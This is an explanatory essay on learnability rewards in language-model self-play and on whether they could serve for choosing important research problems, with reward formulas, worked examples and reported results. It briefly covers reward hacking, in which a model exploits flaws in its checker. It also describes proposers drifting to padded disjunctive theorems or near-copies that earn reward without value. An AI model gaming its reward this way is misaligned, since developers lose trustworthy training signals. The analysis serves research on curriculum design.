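# Learnability and importance as criteria for choosing self-proposed research problems

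## Training tasks, research problems and the two criteria

Learnability and importance are two standards for choosing which problem an AI system should work on next. A problem is learnable if the system would improve by practising on it, and important if its answer would matter. Learnability comes from the training of large language models, some of which now write their own practice problems. Importance is an older standard from science policy, where funders and laboratories must decide which questions deserve money and time.

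The two standards have begun to apply to the same kind of system because it now also takes part in research. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once a machine can produce millions of plausible hypotheses, researchers must choose which questions deserve scarce resources. A system that writes its own training problems already has a way to select problems, but whether that method would work for research depends on what the training loop does.

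### The proposer-solver loop

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and receives a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This training requires many problems with checkable answers, and people have had to write or collect most of them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) warned in *Absolute Zero* that this effort might soon become unsustainable, and built a system in which the model supplies the problems itself.

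A proposer model writes problems, and a solver model attempts them. Zhao and colleagues use a single model for both roles. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) train two copies of one model separately and call the proposer the Challenger. The score comes from a verifier, a program that checks answers. Zhao and colleagues use a Python executor, which runs code and compares outputs.

One recorded task shows how the loop works. The proposer wrote a short program and an input for it. The program takes a list of numbers and a target, and searches for a run of neighbouring numbers that adds up to the target. For the task to count as valid, the executor had to run the program without error, find no call to a list of forbidden packages, and get the same output on a second run. The solver then received the program and its output, 1, but not the input, and had to find an input that would produce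 that output. It tried the list 1, 2 with target 1, traced the program step by step and found that it would return nothing. After more failures it tried 2, −1, 1 with the same target. The running totals of that list are 2, 1 and 2. The last exceeds the second by 1, which matches the target, so the program returns the earlier of those two totals, which is 1. The proposer had used a different input, but the verifier accepted the solver's because it only checks that the program gives the same output.

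One attempt is weak evidence of how hard a task is, so the solver makes several. If it succeeds in three of eight attempts, the solve rate p is 3/8, or 0.375. The solver gets a separate reward for each attempt. The proposer gets a learnability reward, which depends on p and is zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds. The training algorithm then updates both roles. In the next round, the proposer sees some past tasks and an instruction to write something different.

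*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a system that makes eight attempts at each problem and discards the problem if none or all of them succeed. Its solver learns from differences in reward among attempts at the same problem. If three of the eight succeed, the average reward is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above the average and each failure is 0.375 below it. The algorithm can then make attempts like the successes more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the solver has no differences to learn from.

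These training loops all depend on a verifier. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) treats getting a reliable reward signal as the central obstacle, since errors otherwise propagate from round to round and a model can learn to exploit flaws in the checker (reward hacking). It uses formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets its written specification. Huang and colleagues use no external checker and instead count the solver's most frequent answer to a mathematics question as correct, though by GPT-4o's marking the accuracy of those answers fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. They too limit the method to domains where correctness is objective. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found the work concentrated in such domains. So a proposer can mostly earn reward only for problems whose answers a machine can check,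 which narrows the choice of problems before difficulty or importance is considered.

### Learnability and tractability

Zhao and colleagues define the learnability of a task as the improvement they expect in the model after it trains on that task. They compute the reward from the solve rate, as a proxy for this improvement, which they do not measure. A task's solve rate may not match the improvement it produces. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that tasks with the same solve rate can exercise different skills, and that a reward based only on the solve rate does not distinguish the tasks that move the solver towards the abilities its developers want. Learnability also depends on the solver and changes as the solver trains. The task about neighbouring numbers would be hopeless for a weak enough model and trivial for a strong one, and it could go from hopeless to trivial within a single training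 run.

Tractability is how likely a given solver is to solve a problem with given resources. For a training task with a fixed budget per attempt, the solve rate estimates it directly. The term is broader in research. According to *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), it includes whether a project can be completed in a reasonable time with the available resources, which a researcher may not know at the start. AI-written code may turn out slow, and verifying and publishing the results can take a lot of work. Estimates also become outdated quickly, because a project that is infeasible today may be feasible in a few months with better agents. This can be a reason to start an ambitious project early.

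A problem's tractability increases with p and is greatest at p = 1, where the learnability reward is zero. Rewarding learnability therefore does not simply favour easy problems, and the suspicion that it favours tractable work over important work needs a more careful argument.

### Three senses of importance

People often treat tractability as part of a research problem's importance. The mathematician Richard Hamming did so deliberately in *You and Your Research*, the transcript of a 1986 talk (Hamming, 2008). He recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, and said these were not important problems because there was no way to attack them. "It's not the consequence that makes a problem important", he said; what counts is having a reasonable attack. This is sound advice for a scientist planning the coming year, but as a definition it hides the conflict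 between importance and tractability, since no problem could then be both important and out of reach. Below, importance means only how much it would matter to have the answer, so antigravity counts as very important even though it is almost completely intractable.

*Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964) separates the two criteria. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wanted a scale of values for setting priorities among government-supported fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography. His internal criteria, as summarised in Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities*, were whether the field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. These are close to tractability. His external criteria were technological, scientific and social merit, which roughly match three senses of importance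 that are easy to confuse.

One sense of importance is usefulness for a stated goal, such as a technology, a cure or a list of theorems to prove. A problem matters in this sense to the extent that solving it brings the goal closer. Technological merit is of this kind, and so is the reward in *CompassPlay*, which favours a proposed task when training on it would change the solver in much the same direction as training on a chosen set of reference problems. This sense is the easiest to turn into a number, but how well the number measures importance depends on how well the goal was chosen.

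Importance can also mean influence on later research. Weinberg gave the most scientific merit to the field that contributes most to neighbouring fields and sheds the most light on them. People who accept that definition can still disagree about how it applies, as Weinberg and Victor Weisskopf, who ran the European laboratory CERN, did in *Two Open Letters* in June 1964. Weinberg had called high-energy physics remote from the rest of science. Weisskopf accepted his criterion but disagreed with that judgment, citing the violation of parity, the discovery that some particle processes differ from their mirror images. He conceded that the discovery had little practical use in other disciplines, but said it had thoroughly changed physicists' view of symmetry in nature. Weinberg replied that few parts of science needed results from high-energy physics in order to progress, whereas in 1926 the lack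 of a theory of the atom was holding up all of physical science. Weisskopf was weighing the depth of a conceptual change, while Weinberg was weighing how much other work an answer would make possible. An automatic measure that counts later use would tend to produce rankings closer to Weinberg's, at least in the short run.

The remaining sense of importance is value to people outside research, such as patients, users of a technology and the public. It can differ from the other two within a single field. Weisskopf agreed that high-energy physics had little technological merit but claimed that it had great social merit, as a field in which nations had learned to work together.

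*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a more recent list of what makes a scientific question useful. Its first requirement is that the question is not already resolved, which most training tasks fail by design. Among its other requirements are that the question has consequences for other beliefs or applications and is important enough to justify the resources. The paper describes importance as "partly epistemic and partly social".

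### What happens to the answer

In the task about neighbouring numbers, the proposer had written a correct input and the executor had computed the output before the solver made its first attempt, so nobody learned anything from the answer. The system stored the task as an example for later proposals, and the lasting result was a small change in the solver's parameters. A training task usually matters for what the solver learns from it, and the answer is discarded. With a research problem, people want the answer, and any improvement in the solver is a by-product.

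A task can look very much like research and still be a training task. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 generate machine-learning projects on topics such as detecting anomalies in tables of data, each with a baseline program to beat and a script to score the result. From 1,000 topics they obtained 555 working projects, and GPT-5 never beat the baseline on 195 of them. The projects resemble a good deal of published machine learning, but their purpose was to produce training data, and any better anomaly detector was incidental. Cai and colleagues kept about 17,000 filtered records of GPT-5 at work, used them to train smaller models, and reported that those models got better at such projects.

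In theorem proving, a proposer can write a conjecture that nobody has proved, and if a checker accepts the solver's proof, it might be new to mathematics. If someone wants the theorem, the conjecture is both a training task and a research problem. The distinction depends on what people do with the result, not on the subject matter.

The distinction between training tasks and research problems still has practical consequences. One verified proof closes a research problem, even after thousands of failed attempts, while a training task with that record gives the solver almost nothing to learn from. A problem that the solver gets right every time is useless for training, but if its answer matters and nobody has asked for it yet, it makes sense to ask immediately.

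Zhao et al. and Huang et al. propose learnability as a rule for building a curriculum, an ordered supply of practice material. Zhao et al. mention scientific experiments only as a domain where the approach might one day apply. Using the same rule to choose research problems is a further step, and a slightly awkward one, because if the solver's measured success rate on an open problem is above zero, at least one attempt has already solved it. Anyone who wanted to use the rule to filter research problems would have to predict the success rate or measure it on easier related problems.

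The step is still plausible. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls selecting problems "categorically different from problem solving" and observes that current AI scientists leave it to human judgment. It argues that autonomous discovery would require training them to stop relying on outside selection. Developers who took that advice would need a training signal for selection, and learnability is already in use and takes little compute to measure.

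A learnability reward might favour tractable, incremental problems, whose answers add little to what people already know, over important ones. The reasons for this worry come from outside self-play. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) raises the concern that researchers' unspoken criteria for what to pursue will drift towards whatever AI makes easy. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* cites experiments by O'Neill, Ghosal and colleagues in which models with extra training produced hypotheses that a language model judged more feasible and less novel than those from models without it. Neither case involves a learnability reward, so they make the worry reasonable but don't settle the question.

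The other question is whether an automatic signal can stand in for importance. Candidates include measured progress on chosen target problems, the judgments of language models, citations and records of later use. Yu and colleagues call designing a reward that captures novelty or scientific impact "an unresolved problem". Counting a solver's successes takes a verifier and a few repeated attempts, but each candidate signal for importance has to be checked against the particular sense of importance it is supposed to measure.

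## How a learnability reward is computed

Systems that reward a proposer for learnability differ in what they count as a success and in how they turn the number of successes into a reward. Absolute Zero (Zhao et al.) is the easiest to follow because a program checks every answer.

### From a program to a reward in Absolute Zero

Every task in Absolute Zero comes from a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver gets part of this set and has to supply the rest. For example, a program might double a number and add one, so that input 3 gives output 7. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the 3 and has to find the 7. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the 7 and has to find an input that produces 7. In an induction task, it gets several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that fits them.

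For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the Python executor runs them to get the output. For induction, the system picks a stored program, the proposer writes new inputs and a description, and the executor computes the outputs. The solver sees half of the resulting input-output pairs and writes a program. Zhao and colleagues test that program on the other half, so the solver can't pass by listing the answers it has seen. The process can start from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

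The solver then makes n attempts at each valid task. If p is its solve rate, the proposer's reward is

- 0 if p = 0 or p = 1,
- 1 − p otherwise.

With eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for one success, 0.625 for three and 0.125 for seven. A proposal that fails the validity checks scores −1, which is lower than the score for a useless task.

The training algorithm normalises each proposal's reward by subtracting the average reward for proposals of the same task type and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. After this, only relative rewards matter, so doubling all of them would change nothing. R-Zero also normalises its proposer's rewards, so the formulas below can be compared by shape even though their maximum values differ.

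### The expected reward and the number of attempts

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as highest for moderately difficult tasks, where the solver occasionally succeeds. This depends on the system estimating the solve rate from only n attempts, not on the formula alone. If the system knew the true solve rate, a task that the solver gets right once in a thousand attempts would give the proposer a reward of 0.999, almost the maximum. With eight attempts, the solver will almost always fail every time on such a task, and the proposer's reward will be zero.

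The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let p now be the true chance of success on each attempt, with independent attempts. If the reward were always 1 minus the measured solve rate, its expected value would be 1 − p. The special rule for zero makes no difference when every attempt succeeds, because 1 minus the measured rate is already 0. When every attempt fails, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the rule replaces a reward of 1 with 0. The expected reward is therefore

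(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For n = 8 attempts and a solver success probability of p = 0.001, the expected reward is 0.999 − 0.992, or about 0.007. It peaks at about 0.65 near p = 0.26, then falls to 0.50 at p = 0.5 and 0.10 at p = 0.9. The proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about twice in eight attempts.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak for any number of attempts: p = 1 − n^(−1/(n − 1)).

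| Attempts n | Solve rate at the peak | Expected reward at the peak | Expected reward at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.007 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.015 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.061 |
| 1,024 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.640 |

With two attempts, the expected reward simplifies to p(1 − p), which is symmetric about its peak at p = 1/2. As the number of attempts n grows, the peak moves towards zero, roughly in proportion to (ln n)/n. The number of attempts therefore affects how hard the best-rewarded tasks are, as well as how accurate the measurement is. A developer who uses 64 attempts per task rewards the proposer most for much harder problems than one who uses eight.

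### Agreement in place of correctness

R-Zero counts the solver's most frequent answer as correct, so Huang and colleagues let p be the share of ten answers that match it. The core of the proposer's reward is

1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

Five matching answers out of ten give the maximum reward of 1, seven give 0.6, and ten give 0.

This p measures agreement among the solver's attempts, so it can be far from the true solve rate. If all ten attempts give the same wrong answer, p is 1 and the reward is 0, the same as for a question the solver has mastered. If five attempts share one wrong answer and the other five are spread across other wrong answers, the proposer gets the full reward even though the solver was never right. If all ten answers differ, p is 0.1, so even a question the solver has no chance of answering earns 0.2.

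Disagreement among the answers may mean that a question is at the right level of difficulty or that it is badly posed. Huang and colleagues say that very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous question or an unreliable majority answer, so they train the solver only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match. This removes some bad questions, but a question with five votes for the same wrong answer would still pass.

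The system also subtracts a penalty for repetition. It groups the questions in a batch by overlap in wording and subtracts the group's share of the batch from each question's reward, so a question from a group that fills a quarter of the batch loses 0.25. Removing this penalty lowered the average mathematics score of a four-billion-parameter model from 49.07 to 45.76.

A cruder reward can also work. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a reward of 1 for a problem that is neither too easy nor too hard, and 0 otherwise. In arithmetic and algebra, a problem is too easy if all the solver's answers agree and too hard if they all differ. In programming, the proposer writes five unit tests with each problem and is rewarded if the solver's program passes some but not all of them. This reward depends on how many tests a single program passes,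 so the proposer can earn it even when the solver never fully solves the problem.

Although this reward is flat, the arithmetic problems became harder during training. An early one was 563 + 247 − 189, and twenty steps later the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. This probably happened because easy problems earned no reward once the solver's answers to them all agreed.

### The p(1 − p) score

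The formula most closely tied to the word "learnability" comes from *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training agents in simulated robot tasks and game-like mazes. It examines methods for choosing the levels on which an agent trains, such as maps with different walls and goals. These methods are meant to pick the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, but that shortfall is usually too hard to compute, so they estimate it. In a robot-navigation task, the estimates tracked the agent's success rate instead, and the agent spent much of its training on maps it had already mastered.

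Rutherford and colleagues scored each level by p(1 − p) instead. By default, their method generates 5,000 random levels, runs the agent on each, and keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring levels for training alongside fresh random ones. The method did better than the existing methods in four domains. They took the formula from Tzannetos and colleagues, who derived it for two simple learning settings. They also pointed to a similar idea in earlier work by Florensa and colleagues on goals of intermediate difficulty.

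In the informal argument for this score, p represents the chance that the agent gets a successful experience to learn from, and 1 − p represents its room to improve. The product p(1 − p) is therefore a rough measure of expected improvement. This method has no proposer to reward, because a random generator produces the levels and the score is used only to select among them.

The table below compares the formulas at the same true solve rates. The R-Zero column assumes the majority answer is always right and omits the repetition penalty. The flat reward assumes a verifier grades the answers. Figures for eight attempts are averages.

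| True solve rate p | Absolute Zero, p known | Absolute Zero, 8 attempts | R-Zero formula | p(1 − p) | Flat reward, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.470 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.496 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.992 |
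| 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.900 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's formula is the only one that rewards hard tasks more than easy ones. With eight attempts, it gives a task at p = 0.25 about 2.6 times the reward of a task at p = 0.75, while the other formulas give both the same reward. At p = 0.001, every formula gives about 1% of its maximum or less, except Absolute Zero's when the solve rate is known.

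### Why middling solve rates teach most

An attempt that scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has an average score of p. Its squared distance from that average is (1 − p)² when it succeeds and p² when it fails. Weighting these by their probabilities and adding them gives p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The score that Rutherford and colleagues use, p(1 − p), is therefore the variance of a pass/fail outcome. It is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1.

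*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) connects this variance to how much a model can learn. Its method selects questions from an existing dataset and has no proposer. A small training step improves the model's average reward by approximately the step size times the squared length of the gradient, the direction in which the parameters move. Under some assumptions about correlations, this squared length is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. This limit is zero when p is 0 or 1, so such a question contributes nothing.

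A group of eight attempts shows the same pattern. With four successes, each attempt scores 0.5 above or below the average, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. With one success, the differences are 0.875 for the success and −0.125 for each failure, and the squares add up to 0.875. With no successes, the squares add up to 0.

The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which R-Zero uses for both of its models, divides the difference between each reward and the group's mean by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success gets a weight of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four succeed, the weights are 1 and −1. The squared weights add up to 8 in both cases. Foster and colleagues point out that this division removes the link between the variance of the rewards and the expected size of the gradient. They add that several attempts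 to replicate DeepSeek's R1-Zero training run got much better results without the division.

The division doesn't help when all the attempts in a group have the same result, which happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G for G attempts. This formula appears in both *Goldilocks RL* (2026) and *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026). With eight attempts, the chance of a mixed group is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.1 and 0.8% at p = 0.001. These numbers match the flat-reward column above, so the proposer gets a flat reward exactly when the solver has something to learn from. *Explorer-Zero* shows that as p approaches zero, G has to grow in proportion to 1/p to keep the chance of identical results below a fixed level. At p = 0.001, it takes about 693 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

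Absolute Zero compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward across all tasks of the same type, so a task that the solver always fails can still change the solver's parameters. But because every attempt at that task is equally wrong, these changes cancel out over many attempts.

The theory gives an upper bound on improvement, and a question can have high variance but still produce much less improvement than the bound allows. For example, when Foster and colleagues applied the method to Oat-Zero-1.5B, a model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, they found plenty of high-variance questions but almost no improvement. Their abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings says the theory proves that LILO "maximises the expected improvement of the model", but they prove only the upper bound.

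The method helped models that had been less heavily trained. Foster and colleagues sampled at least four times as many questions as they needed, had the model attempt each one eight times, and trained on those with the highest p(1 − p). Across five combinations of algorithm and mathematics dataset, final test accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points, and the models matched the best result from ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. The extra attempts made each step slower, from 220 to 280 seconds in one setup. This is decent evidence that questions of middling difficulty make training more efficient, at least for models of one to two billion parameters.

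Variance can also come from chance. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin just flipped came up heads or tails. The model would be right about half the time, which gives the highest possible p(1 − p), and it could never learn to do better. R-Zero's formula would give this question an average reward of about 0.75 out of 1 over ten random guesses. Absolute Zero's check for repeatable output is meant to exclude such tasks.

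Anyone applying the criterion to open research problems might have to predict the solve rate, which adds another difficulty. *Goldilocks RL* points out that a predicted rate near one half may mean that the predictor can't tell very easy questions from very hard ones. If half the questions in a set have p = 0 and half have p = 1, the average is 0.5, but a model would learn nothing from any of them. The paper's selector is therefore trained to predict how much the rewards vary within a group of attempts, with √(p(1 − p)) as the ideal value.

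### How much the 2025 systems improved

Zhao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. Training raised the combined average of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter model, from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model in their table, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the system had practised only on code. The gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at fourteen billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for a method that used human-written problems.

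Huang and colleagues report in their abstract that R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning. Their results tables instead show gains of 7.36 points on seven mathematics benchmarks (from 42.57 to 49.93) and 4.81 on three general ones (from 26.34 to 31.15). The mathematics average of the larger Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 48.64 to 53.72. Performance later fell when they ran the loop for longer.

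These gains belong to the whole training loop, and the learnability reward accounts for only part of them. Both groups also ran the loop with a proposer that they prompted but did not train for that role:

| Model | Before training | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B (code and mathematics) | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base (mathematics) | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
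| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base (mathematics) | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |

Training the proposer accounted for 1.4 of the 7.0 points that Absolute Zero gained. For R-Zero, it accounted for about 4.9 of 7.4 points on the smaller model and 1.6 of 5.1 on the larger one. In two of the three cases, most of the improvement came from the solver practising on problems written by a prompted model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training the proposer may not be the most critical factor for now. Dropping induction tasks lowered the score of Absolute Zero's 7B model by 3.0 points, about twice as much as leaving the proposer untrained.

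Self-play with the flat reward raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. When Chen and colleagues rewarded format instead, the model reached 82.6% and 55.3%, so better formatting could explain most of the improvement on equations but little of it on multiplication.

### Later variants

Newer systems have mostly kept these formulas and added terms to them. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the solver a code interpreter and keeps R-Zero's formula and repetition penalty. It also rewards the proposer for each time the solver calls the interpreter, up to four calls, which pushes the proposer towards problems that need computation. The average mathematics score of Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 49.2 to 58.2, compared with 54.7 for R-Zero. The interpreter alone, without any training, raised the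 score to 53.2.

Explorer-Zero, from October 2026, applies self-play to long tasks in simulated households, science exercises and phone-style apps, where a proposer often can't tell from the starting point which goals are reachable. Liu and colleagues therefore have the proposer act in the environment first and then describe what it achieved as a task. This shows that the task is possible, and the environment's final state becomes the answer key. Their difficulty reward, 1 − |2p − 1|, is equivalent to R-Zero's formula, except that p is now the rate of verified success.

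The proposer earns a bonus for each intermediate step it records and another for each different type of action it takes. The solver gets partial credit for reaching the recorded steps, so it can learn from a task it never completes. The proposer can also earn its bonuses on such a task, as long as the proposal is valid, because they still count when the solver's success rate p is zero.

Without human-written training tasks, a four-billion-parameter model went from 17% to 85% on the household tasks. In the app environment, a thirty-billion-parameter model went from 25% to 60%, close to the 63% that Liu and colleagues got by training on human-written tasks. Adding the recorded steps accounted for 14 to 19 points in each environment, but it changed both the proposed tasks and the solver's reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

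### What the formulas leave out

The main input to these formulas is a count of successes, matching answers or passed tests. The additional terms measure overlap in wording, tool calls, recorded steps and types of action. These affect the form of a problem, but no term in any of the formulas depends on what the problem is about or whether anyone wants the answer.

People determine the subject of the problems when they choose the environment and write the proposer's instructions. Huang and colleagues ask for a new competition-style mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and Chen and colleagues name a topic such as algebra word problems. Within those limits, the reward doesn't distinguish one subject from another. Foster and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own score, which doesn't measure whether a question is "worth learning", for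 example because it is relevant to the test set.

Suppose a proposer writes two mathematics problems, one a lemma needed for an important proof and the other a contrived exercise, and the solver gets each right in three of eight attempts. Each formula gives the two problems the same reward: 0.625 under Absolute Zero's, 0.75 under R-Zero's if the correct answers are counted as the matching ones, and 0.234 under p(1 − p).

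## What proposers generate when only the solve rate is rewarded

A learnability reward does not depend on what a problem is about, so a proposer can drift towards contrived exercises without losing any reward. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed this drift in a theorem-proving system and tried to prevent it by having a language model score the quality of each problem.

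### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

The system works in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that software can check. Bailey and colleagues chose a fixed set of 3,323 target theorems and counted how many the system proved at least once. The theorems are automatic translations of existing mathematics problems, from grade school to undergraduate level. The researchers removed those that existing provers proved easily, those that a prover could disprove, and those that GPT-5 mini classified as unprovable. A few false statements may remain, so even a perfect prover might not reach 100%.

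The solver and the proposer both start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every target theorem. For each theorem it hasn't yet proved, the proposer reads the theorem and writes a related statement that should be simpler and help with the proof. The solver makes eight attempts at that statement too. The main run lasted about 200 rounds, much longer than earlier experiments of this kind.

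The solve-rate part of the proposer's reward is the same as Absolute Zero's, except that a statement also gets zero if its solve rate is in the top 30% of the batch.

When Bailey and colleagues used a reward based only on the solve rate, the proposer's statements changed late in the run, after about four million attempts by the solver. The share whose conclusions were disjunctions, meaning several claims joined by "or", rose to over 80%, compared with below 10% among the target theorems. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the average length of those in the target set. In one example, the proposer started from a theorem about side lengths and by round 195 had produced a tangled list of alternatives. Given the same theorem, the version of the system with a quality score wrote a related statement that assumed an ordering of the sides, an assumption that a proof by cases needs anyway.

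This probably happens partly because a disjunction is true if any one of its claims is true, so the solver only has to prove one of them. A proposer can put a provable claim among several others and get a statement that the solver proves on only some attempts. Such a statement earns a good reward and takes no mathematical insight to write.

Without the quality score, the proposer gave the solver far more solvable statements to train on. These statements weren't too easy, and by the usual test they were good training material, but the solver proved fewer of the target theorems than it did with the score.

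### The Guide

Bailey and colleagues call their quality scorer the Guide. It is another copy of the same 7B model, which they fine-tuned on 2,048 examples so that its answers would follow the required format. It doesn't learn during self-play. The Guide reads the target theorem and the proposed statement, and gives three marks:

- relevance, from 0 (trivial and unrelated, or a copy of the target with the variables renamed) to 5 (proving it would make the target dramatically easier);
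- complexity of the conclusion, from 0 (a single clear claim) to 4 (three or more largely unrelated claims with "or" between them, or logic too deeply nested to follow);
- redundancy, which is 1 if the statement has premises that its proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise.

If complexity is 3 or 4, the score is zero. Otherwise it is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 8. The system multiplies this score by the solve-rate reward and rescales the products within each batch. Suppose the solver proves a statement in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. Its reward before rescaling is 0.75 × 6, or 4.5. With a complexity of 3, the same statement would earn nothing, however relevant it was. Because the two parts multiply, a proposer can't make up for a worthless statement by getting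 its difficulty right.

Bailey and colleagues did a long test run, checked the resulting problems for flaws, and rewrote the Guide's rubric to give problems with those flaws lower scores. Their core hypothesis is that language models can judge whether a smaller problem is useful for reaching a goal. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of that judgment from the effect of giving the model a list of faults that people had already found. The rubric also names disjunctions explicitly, so it isn't surprising that few appeared once the Guide was scoring. The number of target theorems the solver proved is a better test than the scarcity of disjunctions.

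### How much each part contributed

To compare versions of the system, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved so far and extrapolated it to a ceiling. The ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1%. When they dropped the last 30% of the data from the main run, its fitted ceiling fell by 1.6%, about as much as the gap between the two versions. The version with the Guide was ahead at every point in training, so the benefit is probably real, but it is small compared with the change in the statements.

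Showing the proposer a target theorem mattered more. In another version, the proposer had no target or Guide, only a fixed instruction to write an interesting theorem from any area of mathematics. It produced many statements that were hard for the solver, and the system did no better than plain reinforcement learning on the 3,323 theorems. The version with targets but no Guide did substantially better than both.

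Bailey and colleagues also tried a proposer that they never trained. The solver soon mastered the kinds of statement this proposer wrote and ran short of useful practice. This setup did better than plain reinforcement learning but worse than training the proposer on the solve rate alone. Rewarding the solve rate therefore helped, even though it eventually produced convoluted statements, as long as each statement started from a theorem that somebody wanted proved.

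A solve-rate reward can also become uninformative. When the solver was trained with a different algorithm, its eight attempts at each problem became nearly identical, so most solve rates were either 0 or 1. The proposer then had almost nothing to learn from, and self-play added essentially nothing to what the solver achieved on its own.

The full system's fitted ceiling was 7% higher than that of plain reinforcement learning, and it passed the lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. Plain reinforcement learning left 1,346 theorems unproved after four million attempts. The full system proved almost 10% of these, though it had eight million attempts. It also overtook DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times larger, but the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the 7B model had about 1,600 over 200 rounds and trained on its successes along the way. The comparison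 helps gauge how hard the theorems are, but it doesn't show that the 7B model is the better prover in general.

Some evidence suggests that the proposed statements worked as stepping stones. For the last 300 theorems that the system proved, the statements written for each theorem were suitable for training more often as its proof approached. But the same trend would be expected if the solver was simply getting better at everything, so it doesn't establish that the statements helped.

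A later experiment on the same 3,323 theorems suggests that other rewards also have shortcuts. In *CompassPlay*, each proposal starts from a theorem the solver has already proved, which is also the reference problem for the proposer's reward. The easiest way to match the reference is to repeat it. By round 75, 96% of the statements eligible for reward were near copies, and many only had their variables renamed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty stopped the copying. That version proved 2,031 theorems in 150 rounds, against 2,010 with a solve-rate reward, and reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference of 21 theorems means little. Under the solve-rate reward, copies fell below 1% of eligible statements by round 40, so a reward can discourage copying without correcting other faults.

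### Harder tasks in Absolute Zero

The Lean runs were unusually long. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) describe a shorter experiment in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, which examined the tasks that Absolute Zero's proposer writes over the course of training. They sampled 800 deduction tasks from different stages. In these tasks, the solver has to work out a program's output. Two fixed models attempted each task eight times, a 7B model that had been through self-play and the original model it started from. Later tasks had lower solve rates and drew longer answers. Because neither model was changing, the tasks themselves had become harder for them.

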